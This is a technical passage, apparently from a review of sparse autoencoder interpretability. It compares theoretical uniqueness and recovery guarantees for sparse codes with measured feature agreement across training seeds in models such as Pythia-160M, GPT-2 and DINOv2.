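The first k atoms are perpendicular. Two more lie in the plane spanned by the last two of these, and all remaining atoms lie in the space spanned by the first k. Any reconstruction can then be written exactly with the first k atoms, or with the two extra atoms replacing the last two of those k. If the reconstruction has a component in that plane, at least one of these two codes has a different support from the encoder's code.

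For k = 2, the dictionary might include

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (0.89, 0.45), a₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The point (1, 1) is a₁ + a₂, but it is also 0.75 times a₃ + a₄. Two training runs could learn the same four atoms while one always encoded this activation with a₁ and a₂ and the other with a₃ and a₄. Reducing the reconstruction error would not resolve this difference, because both codes are already exact.

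The theorem proves only that such a dictionary exists, and the dictionary it uses is extreme. At the small size, all 4,096 atoms would have to lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions, where they could reconstruct very little of a real activation. The rival code may also need negative entries, which a standard SAE does not allow. In the example, a₃ and a₄ can represent (1, 0) only if a₄ has a negative coefficient.

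The same ambiguity can arise without this construction, in any dictionary where four atoms lie in one plane and the data include activations between the inner two. If the atoms are only close to a plane, the codes give slightly different reconstructions, but a residual with 41% of the activation's norm can easily hide the difference. For this reason, Nelson and colleagues compare codes as well as dictionaries across runs, after matching the atoms by cosine similarity.

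## Do guarantees for typical inputs survive at this scale?

The isometry condition on observed supports must still hold for every combination of atoms that occurs. A typical-case guarantee allows failure on a small share of inputs, but it assumes randomness in the coefficient signs, the choice of active atoms, the noise or the dictionary.

### Random signs

The mildest change is to keep the dictionary fixed and randomize only the signs of the active coefficients. Basis pursuit recovers a code if, for every inactive atom, a weighted sum of the signs of the k active coefficients lies between −1 and 1. The weights depend on the inactive atom's overlap with the active ones. The sum grows like kμ in the worst case, where all the terms have the same sign, but like √k μ with random signs, because most of the terms cancel.

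Pfander and colleagues restate the resulting theorem, which is due to Tropp. It assumes that the eigenvalues of the active atoms' Gram matrix lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The weights for one inactive atom then have a combined length of at most 2μ√k, and a standard tail bound puts the chance that this atom fails its test at 2exp(−1/(8μ²k)). Adding this up over the dictionary gives

probability of failure ≤ 2N exp(−1/(8μ²k))

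The bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires k to be less than 1/(8μ² ln 2N). The table compares this limit with the worst-case coherence ceiling.

| Reference size | Worst case, best conceivable dictionary | Random signs, same dictionary, bound below 1 | Random signs, same dictionary, bound below 1% | Random signs, random dictionary | Active features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
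| Small | 15 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 32 | 35 | 26 | 0 | 100 |
| Large | 45 | 56 | 45 | 0 | 300 |

Assuming random signs barely helps. At the small size, the random-sign theorem covers fewer active features than the worst-case theorem, even though its guarantee is weaker. The factor ln 2N, which comes from testing every inactive atom, cancels the gain from random signs unless μ is below about 1/(4 ln 2N). At the medium size that threshold is 0.017, and no dictionary of that shape can have μ below 0.016.

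For a random dictionary, the theorem does not cover even one active feature, a case the worst-case theorem easily covers. At the medium size, the theorem would require about 6,500 dimensions to cover one active feature and about 650,000 to cover 100.

The eigenvalue requirement is a smaller obstacle than it looks, since a typical group of 100 random atoms at the medium size has eigenvalues between 0.71 and 1.34. Proving this from coherence is much harder. Tropp's theorem on random supports, which Pfander and colleagues also restate, contains a constant of 144. For their dictionary of n² atoms with coherence 1/√n and n = 4,093, the theorem covers only three active features and allows failure up to 53% of the time. In their numerical experiments, basis pursuit worked on such dictionaries up to about n/(2 ln n) active features, which would be 246 here.

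*Two are better than one* gives guarantees that do not need random signs. They rely on the strong coherence property, which has two parts. The coherence must satisfy

μ ≤ 1/(164 ln N)

and no atom's average cosine with the other atoms may exceed μ/√n in absolute value. (Positive and negative cosines cancel in this average, so it is usually much smaller than μ.) At the three sizes the limit on μ is 0.0007, 0.0004 and 0.0004. The Welch bound is 44, 35 and 31 times larger, so no dictionary of these shapes has the property. A dictionary of 1,048,576 atoms could have it only in about 872,000 dimensions or more, where it would hardly be overcomplete.

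The paper describes 164 as far from optimal, and one of its theorems requires only μ ≤ 1/(15√ln N), which an ideal dictionary of the medium size could meet. For such a dictionary, the theorem guarantees that decoding roughly preserves the length of most sparse codes, but the guarantee covers only codes with one active feature, even if the squared length is allowed to double.

*Two are better than one* also analyses one-step thresholding, which resembles an SAE's encoder. The algorithm takes the inner product of the activation with every atom, keeps the atoms that score above a threshold and fits their coefficients by least squares. The paper proves that this works despite random noise when k is at most n/(10,116 ln N), in the best case, where the dictionary stretches codes as little as possible. This bound has the n/log N scaling that makes typical-case results attractive, but with that constant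 the guarantee requires about 140,000 dimensions per active feature at the medium size.

*Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) proves a stable version of basis pursuit for random supports and signs, again with explicit constants. Like Tropp's theorems, the result applies to dictionaries shown to satisfy certain statistical conditions. All these results must hold for every dictionary with the stated coherence, which weakens the guarantees they can give.

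### An exact calculation for random dictionaries

If the dictionary is random, the error of ℓ1 methods can be calculated instead of bounded. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) does this in the limit where n, N and k grow in fixed proportion. It studies the LASSO, the penalised form of basis pursuit, with a Gaussian dictionary and Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each entry.

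The calculation starts with a single coefficient observed in noise of standard deviation s. Soft thresholding sets the observation to zero if its absolute value is below τs, and otherwise moves it towards zero by τs. Write p for k/N, the share of coefficients that are nonzero. Whatever sizes the nonzero coefficients have, the expected squared error is at most s² times

p(1 + τ²) + (1 − p)[2(1 + τ²)Φ(−τ) − 2τφ(τ)]

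where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−τ) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −τ. The first term is the cost of shrinking real coefficients, and the second is the cost of noise that gets past the threshold. The best choice of τ makes the sum as small as possible, and that minimum is the minimax risk M. Setting the derivative to zero also gives a simpler expression for it:

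M = p + 2(1 − p)Φ(−τ)

With a dictionary, every coefficient also suffers interference from errors in the others. For Gaussian atoms this interference behaves like additional noise, with variance equal to the squared length of the whole code error divided by n. Let v be the total variance, noise and interference together. The N coefficients then have a combined squared error of NMv, so

v = σ² + (N/n)Mv

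Write δ for n/N (here only; elsewhere δ is the isometry constant). Solving for v gives σ²/(1 − M/δ), and the average squared error per coefficient, divided by σ², is

M / (1 − M/δ)

Donoho and colleagues call this the noise sensitivity. It becomes infinite when M reaches δ, because each round of interference then adds at least as much error as the previous one removed. They found that this happens at the sparsity where basis pursuit stops recovering typical codes from exact data.

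At the medium size, p is 100/1,048,576, or 0.0000954, and the best τ is 3.25. Shrinkage contributes 0.00110 to M and false alarms contribute 0.00016, so M is 0.00126. Since δ is 1/256, or 0.00391, M/δ is 0.32 and the noise sensitivity is 0.00126/0.68 = 0.00185. This is an average over a million coefficients. Multiplying it by N/n = 256 shows that the squared length of the whole code error is 0.47 times that of the whole noise vector.

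| Reference size | M | M/δ | Squared code error ÷ squared noise | Same, codes without negative entries | k at which the error diverges | k in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.060 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 182 | 40 |
| Medium | 0.00126 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 370 | 100 |
| Large | 0.00015 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 503 | 300 |

All three sparsities are below the point of divergence. If noise makes up the published unexplained fraction of the activation's squared length, the code error is 0.28, 0.31 and 0.77 times the length of the activation, whereas the worst-case bounds for Gaussian dictionaries were 2.9, 2.6 and 5.8. The theory is clearly informative at the first two sizes but close to useless at the large size, because noise makes up 35% of the squared length there. The true code is then only 0.81 times as long as the activation, so the zero code has an error of 0.81, almost as low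 as 0.77.

The large size also depends on the guess that Claude 3 Sonnet's activations have 8,192 dimensions. If they had fewer than about 5,150, the sensitivity would be infinite. If they had 16,384, the ratio in the table would drop from 1.7 to 0.46.

Pfander and colleagues and Blanchard and colleagues both quote a rule that basis pursuit recovers most k-sparse codes from about 2k ln(N/n) dimensions. The divergence points agree fairly well with this rule, which gives 369 active features at the medium size and 492 at the large one. At the small size it gives 229, which is too high, because the rule assumes many more atoms than dimensions.

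By the same calculation, 100 active features out of a million require NM dimensions, or about 1,320, well below the 13,500 needed for restricted isometry. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' estimate of 920 was somewhat low, but their conclusion that 4,096 dimensions are enough is right for typical codes in a random dictionary. *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing* (Montanari, 2010) gives the usual approximation for very sparse codes, M ≈ 2p ln(1/p), which is 40% too high at this size.

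The divergence is a limitation of ℓ1 methods. In *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, Wu and Verdú (2012) study the best possible decoder, given the distribution of the coefficients and unlimited computing time. For Gaussian dictionaries, this decoder's noise sensitivity stays bounded as long as the number of active features is below n, which is 4,096 at the medium size. They also show that ℓ1 minimisation falls furthest short of this limit when codes are very sparse, as SAE codes are.

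### A small error can hide many false features

The theory bounds the distance between two codes, but a small distance doesn't mean that the right features are active. In the expression for M, p is the share of atoms in the true code, and 2(1 − p)Φ(−τ) is the share of atoms outside it that noise pushes past the threshold. Together they give the share of all atoms that the LASSO activates when the true coefficients are large. At the small size, the LASSO activates 246 atoms, of which 40 belong to the true code. It activates about 1,320 for 100 true features at the medium size, and about 5,150 for 300 at the large size.

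Most false coefficients are small, so keeping only the k largest removes many of them. Suppose that all true features are equally strong. At the medium size, each has a coefficient 10.5 times the effective noise level √v, while the largest of a million false values is typically about 5 times that level, so the 100 largest coefficients are the right ones. At the large size, the true coefficients are only 4.6 times the noise level, and 34 million atoms produce many false values that large.

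The same approach applies to a single-pass encoder. If the encoder is the transpose of the dictionary, each score is the true coefficient plus interference from the rest of the activation. For an activation of length 1, this interference has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The next table shows how many of the k strongest atoms would be correct.

| Reference size | One pass | LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
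| Medium | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Large | 112 of 300 | about 150 of 300 |

A trained encoder can do better than the transpose because it can learn different directions. But the gap at the small size shows that a single pass can miss a fifth of the active features even with a perfect dictionary. Solving for the code removes that error because each better estimate reduces the interference in the next estimate.

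Recovery is easier when all active features are equally strong. At the medium size, a feature a third as strong as the others has a coefficient 3.5 times the noise level, and nearly 500 inactive atoms would look at least as strong. A monitor for that feature would have to accept hundreds of false candidates on every token or miss the feature much of the time. The guarantee for typical inputs covers the code as a whole and its strong features, but provides little information about weak ones.

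### Recovery experiments on synthetic data

Nelson and colleagues ran an experiment that matches the random model closely. They drew 4,096 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions as the true dictionary. To make a code, they drew 4,096 Gaussian numbers and set all but the 40 largest in absolute value to zero. They added no noise. Forty active features is far above the coherence ceiling of two or three for such a dictionary, but well below the 182 at which the LASSO breaks down, so the asymptotic theory predicts that the LASSO will succeed.

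They trained several SAEs on this data from different random starts, matched their atoms by cosine similarity and measured the overlap between their active sets. The overlap is the number of atoms that both codes use divided by the number that at least one uses. They also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, using the SAEs' learned dictionaries. In a second version of the experiment, the true atoms came in clusters.

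| SAE | Random atoms: error | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, pursuit | Clustered atoms: error | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.357 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

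With random atoms, the five-step encoder makes separate training runs agree almost perfectly. The overlaps measure agreement between runs, not with the true codes. But these runs also reconstruct the data almost exactly, and their matched atoms have an average cosine of 0.999, so it would be very surprising if they had all learned the same wrong solution.

The other rows show two separate reasons for failure. The standard TopK SAE fails largely because its coefficients cannot be negative. The true coefficients are negative half the time, so it would need 8,192 atoms to represent both directions of every feature, and it has 4,096. If features in language models are mostly present or absent rather than positive or negative, this experiment is unfair to TopK.

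AbsTopK removes the restriction, and the dictionaries then match well from run to run, with an average cosine of 0.935. With these dictionaries, pursuit reaches an overlap of 0.914, while the SAE's own encoder reaches only 0.487. So most of the information was already in the dictionary, but a single pass could not extract it. The calculation for a one-pass encoder also implies some loss. On noiseless data like this, the transpose of a perfect dictionary would find about 35 of the 40 features, and the transpose of an imperfect one would find fewer.

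Clustering lowers accuracy even without noise. The best runs share about 37 of 40 active features instead of nearly all of them, and they leave 4% of the data unexplained although an exact solution exists. Pursuit on the AbsTopK dictionaries falls from 0.914 to 0.675. Adding the isometry penalty raises that only to 0.706, even though the penalty cuts the overlap score within groups from 0.229 to 0.095.

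The way the codes were made also favours recovery. Keeping the 40 largest of 4,096 Gaussian numbers leaves magnitudes between roughly 2.6 and 3.7. The strongest active feature is then only about 1.4 times as strong as the weakest, so there are no weak features for recovery to miss. The active sets are uniformly random, so no two features tend to appear together.

### What a learned dictionary changes

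Language models differ from this model in several ways: some features are common and others extremely rare, features occur together, the residual contains structure, and SAE codes have no negative entries. For a Gaussian dictionary, none of these differences invalidates the theory on its own.

The reason is symmetry. Reordering the atoms of a Gaussian dictionary, or flipping the signs of some of them, gives an equally likely dictionary. The LASSO's error on a given code therefore depends on the sizes of the coefficients, but not on their signs or which atoms they belong to. Rotating the whole space also gives an equally likely dictionary, so the error depends on the length of the noise vector but not its direction. Features can therefore occur together at any frequency, and the residual can point in any direction, provided that the dictionary is independent of both.

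A learned dictionary cannot be independent of the activations, because training fits its atoms to them. In the "animal" and "dog" example, the two atoms overlap because the features occur together. Suppose the medium-size dictionary has 100 active atoms with equal coefficients of 0.089, and 99 of them have a cosine of magnitude 0.03 with some inactive atom. If the signs of those cosines are random, the inactive atom gets a score of about 0.027, well below a real coefficient. If they are all positive, it gets 0.27, three times the coefficient of a feature that is present. The random-sign theorem excludes this second case by assuming random signs, which SAE codes do not have.

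The direction of the residual matters similarly. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9 and the coefficient is again 0.089, exchanging one for the other moves the reconstruction by 0.04. When a residual containing 20% of the activation's squared length is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation in any direction is 0.007, and it makes the wrong atom fit better only about 0.2% of the time. If the same residual is confined to 100 dimensions that include the difference between the two atoms, the standard deviation rises to 0.045 and the wrong atom fits better a third of the time. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map can predict much of the residual from the activation, which suggests that SAE residuals are closer to the confined case.

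A result is universal if it holds for a broad class of random dictionaries, not only Gaussian ones. When Donoho and colleagues wrote, their equations for the interference had already been proved correct for Gaussian matrices, and Montanari's survey describes exact limits for the LASSO's error. Donoho and colleagues expected the same formulas to hold for independent entries from another distribution with the same mean and variance and no heavy tails, but they called a proof for a broader class an outstanding challenge.

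This kind of universality would cover, for example, a dictionary whose entries are all ±1/√n. It wouldn't cover clusters of similar atoms, atoms that overlap because their features occur together, or a residual that lines up with the atoms, because the entries are then not independent of one another or of the data. It also wouldn't cover an SAE's encoder, because the formulas describe the LASSO. Pfander and colleagues' experiments go somewhat further than the expected theorem, since their dictionary is highly structured and still follows the Gaussian threshold. But its atoms are spread almost as evenly as possible, so it is a poor test for clusters.

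A theorem in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (Schnass, 2026) does deal with clusters and unequal frequencies. The work was motivated by wavelet dictionaries, which contain many nearly parallel atoms. A random active set from such a dictionary is very likely to contain a nearly parallel pair, so even a guarantee for most codes fails. Schnass therefore draws active sets at random but rejects any set in which two atoms have a cosine above a chosen limit μ₀. Each atom may have its own probability of being drawn.

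This is a better description of what a sequential encoder such as MP-SAE does, since it rarely selects two similar atoms for the same input. The dictionary as a whole may contain any number of near-duplicates. If all atoms are equally likely and the set has a nominal size of k, the chance that some eigenvalue of the active atoms' Gram matrix is more than r away from 1 is at most

54N exp(−min{ r/(6μ₀), Nr²/(36k‖A‖²) })

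for r of at least 6k‖A‖²/N, where ‖A‖ is again the dictionary's largest stretching factor. In the best case ‖A‖² is N/n. To show that the active atoms are linearly independent, r must be below 1, and at the medium size the bound then allows at most six active features. It also requires every cosine among them to be below 0.0093, whereas two random atoms have an average absolute cosine of 0.0125. With 100 active features the smallest r that the theorem can certify is about 4, which says nothing about independence. (The true deviation for 100 random atoms is about 0.34.)

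When atoms are active with unequal frequencies, Schnass sums each atom's squared cosines with the other atoms, weighting each by how often the other atom is active. The largest of these sums replaces k‖A‖²/N in the exponent. Overlap with a common feature therefore increases the sum more than the same overlap with a rare one. This seems the right quantity to measure on an SAE, even though the constants are too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about one. The theorem covers only the atoms that are active together, so it cannot guarantee that a code is unique.

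Nelson and colleagues' five-step SAEs agreed almost perfectly on random atoms, but on Pythia-160M their overlap was only 0.375, or about 22 shared features out of 40. Under the random model, a LASSO solver with the right dictionary would find all 40 features at Pythia-160M's reconstruction error if they were equally strong. Unequal strengths and differences between the learned dictionaries could both contribute to the gap, and Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation.

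## Are trained sparse autoencoders as unstable as the bounds allow?

A vacuous bound allows instability but does not show that it occurs. Researchers measure instability by training the same SAE several times from different random seeds, which set the initial weights, and comparing the results. Agreement between runs would not prove that they had found the model's true features, because two runs can make the same mistake.

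### How much of the dictionary reappears

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 atoms, on one sublayer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the atoms one to one with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the atoms were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with 131,072 atoms.

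The atoms without a counterpart were often meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine between the two atoms was 0.10. Adding runs with different seeds reduces the share of unmatched atoms only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of the atoms in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight.

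Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream of the same model and found an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK, compared with about 0.15 for random atoms. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. In one comparison, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and the rest ranged down to 0.07. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size of the other study's, did not require the encoder directions to match, and selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

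The papers do conflict on architecture. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. Part of the difference may come from rarely active atoms, which lower an average that counts every atom equally. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many such atoms.

In both studies, stability depends strongly on how often an atom is active. For the TopK SAE, Song and colleagues report an average cosine between matched atoms of 0.51 for those active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, 0.84 for those active on roughly 54 to 1,200, and 0.96 for the 33 most active. Herman and Strohmer's theorem on inexact dictionaries can cover both runs only if every matched pair has a cosine above about 0.93. Of the five frequency groups, only the group of 33 atoms has an average that high.

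A much larger replication found the same division between common and rare atoms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and 64 active at once. On average, an atom from one run had a counterpart, again with a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other runs. Few atoms were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Removing stable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

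This is reassuring for summarising what a model usually does, but less so for monitoring a rare behaviour, because the atom for that behaviour is less likely to reappear in another run.

Agreement across seeds falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia-160M, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches across seeds for 91.8% of atoms in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The largest SAE also used twice as many active atoms, which may account for some of the drop. The widest dictionaries in use have millions of atoms, so the published figures probably overstate their agreement.

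The lowest agreement comes from comparing when atoms are active instead of where they point. Mendoza-Smith trained two ordinary dense SAEs on Pythia-70M as a baseline for his expander SAEs. He scored each pair of atoms, one from each SAE, by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. For 68% of the atoms in one SAE, no atom in the other scored as high as 0.1. If two atoms are active equally often, a score below 0.1 means that each is inactive on more than 80% of the tokens that activate the other.

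The 68% is less alarming than it seems, partly because rare atoms have low scores by chance. Randomly placed activity with the same frequencies would have left nearly all atoms unmatched. These SAEs were also trained on only 200,000 distinct activations, whereas Paulo and Belrose used billions of tokens and found that agreement increases with training.

### The measured codes beside the bounds

The stability theorems concern codes, and Nelson and colleagues also compared codes between runs. The table converts their overlap scores into the approximate number of active atoms, out of 40, that both runs used. The best-case bound is 2√u, where u is the reconstruction error. AbsTopK allows negative coefficients.

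| SAE | u | Best-case bound | Measured code distance | Atoms shared, encoder | Atoms shared, pursuit | Dictionary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 23 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 31 | 23 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M, with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 28 | 26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-160M, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 22 | 20 | 0.80 |
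| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 27 | 19 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 28 | 22 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2, with isometry penalty | 0.237 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 30 | 22 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 21 | 19 | 0.81 |

The bound and the measured distance use different units. Nelson and colleagues scaled activations to length 1, so the bound is a multiple of the activation's length, but they divided the measured distance by the average length of the codes. This makes no difference under three favourable assumptions: decoding preserves lengths, the decoder bias is zero, and every code has the best coefficients for its atoms. Then by Pythagoras each code has length √(1 − u), and the two reconstructions are at most 2√(u(1 − u)) apart. Dividing this distance by the code length gives 2√u, the original bound.

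Relaxing the assumptions raises the limit. For the first row, it rises to 0.89 if the coefficients need not be the best ones but the codes keep the same length. It rises to 1.15 if the bias leaves only half of the activation's squared length for the code to explain.

The best-case bound also assumes that both runs share one dictionary, which they do not. Accounting for the difference between their dictionaries raised the limit to about 1.44 at this size, even with perfect isometry. The measured 0.49 is about a third of that limit and about 60% of the shared-dictionary limit. Two random active sets of 40 atoms out of 4,096 would share less than one atom on average, whereas these two runs share 23. So trained SAEs are considerably more stable than the bounds guarantee, although the two runs still differ in 17 of their 40 active features.

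Most of those 17 must be weak. If all 40 coefficients were equal, differing on 17 of them would put the codes about 0.93 apart. At a distance of 0.49, the atoms that appear in only one code can carry at most about 12% of its squared length. The codes mostly match on strong features and differ mainly on weak ones, where the theory for typical inputs also gives little assurance.

A distance of 0.49 may still make the codes look more stable than they are. If a few strong atoms are active on almost every token, even the codes for unrelated tokens are less than 1.41 apart. Massive activations can have this effect, so the distance between codes for randomly paired tokens would be a useful baseline.

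The bounds are also poor predictors of which SAE is more stable. On DINOv2, ranking the four SAEs by their bounds exactly reverses their ranking by measured distance. Four SAEs are too few to establish a trend, but something other than reconstruction error determines much of the agreement.

### The encoder's gap from the best code

The basic bound doesn't show how close an SAE's one-pass encoder comes to the best code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one-pass encoding as trading precision for speed. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code for the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough to return the best code for every activation and training finds the right weights.

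Matching pursuit gives a lower limit on the gap. Mendoza-Smith reports that it reduced error by 15 to 25% for expander SAEs and lowered a dense SAE's relative error from 0.343 to 0.270, which lowers the best-case bound from 0.69 to 0.54. In the expander SAE with seven nonzero entries per atom, choosing all 64 atoms at once barely improved on the encoder's error of 0.570. Choosing them one at a time lowered the error to 0.458 but took 135 times as long as the encoder. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing each atom based on the ones already chosen.

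The gap was much smaller in the released SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, at 3 to 5% of the unexplained variance, compared with 38% for Mendoza-Smith's dense SAE. He trained his SAEs on far less data, which may have left their encoders further from optimal.

The gap does not seem to be the main reason runs disagree. If it were, replacing both encoders with pursuit should make the runs' codes more similar. It did on synthetic data, but in all eight rows of the table the pursuit codes share fewer atoms than the encoders' codes. This may be because each choice in pursuit depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference between two dictionaries can grow with each choice.

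Barin-Pacela and colleagues similarly conclude that the main problem is learning the dictionary, because many of the SAE's atoms point in the wrong direction. They kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative solver that works on each activation separately. On synthetic data with new combinations of features, this did not close the gap to the true codes. The same solver recovered the codes almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary.

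### Why better reconstruction can mean less agreement

The five-step encoder gave the lowest error on Pythia-160M, 0.148 compared with 0.179 for the SAE with the same isometry penalty and a one-pass encoder. But with five steps, the number of shared active atoms fell from about 28 to 22, and the average cosine between matched atoms fell from 0.86 to 0.80. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because the measured distance rose only from 0.26 to 0.30 and stayed well below the bound, which fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

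On synthetic data from random atoms, the same encoder had made the runs agree almost perfectly. That data had an exact 40-sparse solution, and a lower error brought each run closer to it. Real activations may have no exact solution with 40 atoms. If many different dictionaries can reach an error of 0.148, an encoder that is better at reducing error allows training to end at more of them. A one-pass encoder can produce fewer codes, and this restriction may fix parts of the dictionary in the same way in every run.

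Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to optimisation because the low error suggests that the encoder is expressive enough. They also acknowledge that 4,096 atoms may be too few for these activations. The dictionaries became less consistent, since the number of shared atoms still fell from about 26 to 20 when pursuit replaced both encoders. Freezing one dictionary and training several five-step encoders on it would show how much of the disagreement remains when the atoms are the same.

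There is other evidence that optimisation matters. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE loss. Longer training reduces those differences, and in experiments by Song and colleagues, agreement between BatchTopK SAEs was still rising after 250,000 training steps. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the extra freedom that training has when the encoder and decoder have separate weights. Its method for keeping them aligned increased agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

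SAEs can also agree because they shared a starting point. *Aligned Training* reports that this explains the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, a design that restricts where atoms can lie. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so comparing SAEs within that collection cannot show how much depends on the seed.

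### A wrong number of active features

In the theorems, k is given, but anyone who trains an SAE has to choose it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that choosing a k below the true number of active features can make the correct dictionary unstable under training.

Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 are sometimes active together, but the SAE can use only one atom at a time. When both features are active, an SAE with the correct atoms captures one and leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting one atom by a small angle θ towards the other reduces that error to 1 − sin 2θ, or about 1 − 2θ. On activations that contain only the tilted atom's feature, the tilt raises the squared error from 0 to sin²θ, or about θ². For a small enough tilt, the decrease outweighs the increase, so training moves away from the correct dictionary.

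Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result and demonstrate it with five perpendicular features, two of which are active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. They initialised an SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active atoms on average. The atoms for the other four features all tilted towards the first feature. When they made the correlation negative, those atoms tilted away from the first feature.

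In a larger experiment with 11 active features on average, an SAE limited to five active features reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A stability bound computed from these errors would be tighter for the SAE's incorrect dictionary than for the correct one. Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity would also favor the incorrect one.

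Different seeds may well learn the same tilted atoms, because the tilt follows correlations in the data. So a wrong k can produce features that are consistent across seeds but wrong. This may help explain why Paulo and Belrose found that increasing k reduced agreement, although a larger k also adds weak features, which are harder to reproduce. In synthetic experiments with a known dictionary, Song and colleagues found that agreement fell when k was too small or too large.

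To find a suitable k for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms and measured the average absolute cosine between atoms, which should rise when atoms mix several features. On both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once k fell below about 200. SAEs with k near 200 did best at detecting known concepts from a few atoms. They caution that the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range of k, so the metric is better at ruling out bad values than at identifying the best one.

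Many released SAEs use fewer than 100 active features (k). If the true number is closer to 200, raising k to match would move SAEs even further from the theorems' conditions. For the Gemma SAEs, coherence could guarantee unique codes for at most 25 active features, no matter which dictionary is learned.

### Features that are not single directions

The sparse model assigns one direction to each feature, but some features may need a plane or a larger subspace. Shi and colleagues' survey discusses these as nonlinear features. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds may approximate the same curved feature in different ways.

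Two SAE runs can agree by the usual threshold and still use different numbers of features for the same activation. Suppose the first run places four atoms in a plane, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Every point in the plane is then an exact sum of at most two atoms with nonnegative coefficients. The same would be true for a second run that placed its atoms at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. An activation of length 1 at 0 degrees uses one atom in the first run but two in the second, each with a coefficient of 0.71. The best matches between the dictionaries have a cosine of 0.71, which is high enough to pass the threshold.

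Perfect reconstruction would not remove this ambiguity. Restricted isometry rules it out by forbidding opposite atoms, but each dictionary contains opposite atoms, so the condition does not describe the dictionaries that training produces. Comparing the planes that the atoms span, instead of the individual atoms, would show perfect agreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in their 96 SAEs. Individual unstable atoms seldom reappeared in other runs, but the subspace spanned by one run's unstable atoms also fitted those of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms by their direction worked about as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on. SAEs trained on synthetic data whose features lay in a low-dimensional subspace likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

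However, the effective dimension of the unstable atoms was about 60% of that of the whole space. A random subspace of that size contains about 60% of an average vector's squared length, so the fit is evidence of shared structure only if it exceeds 60%. The classifier's transfer is more convincing, because it shows that unstable atoms occupy similar regions in different runs.

### Is there a canonical dictionary to find?

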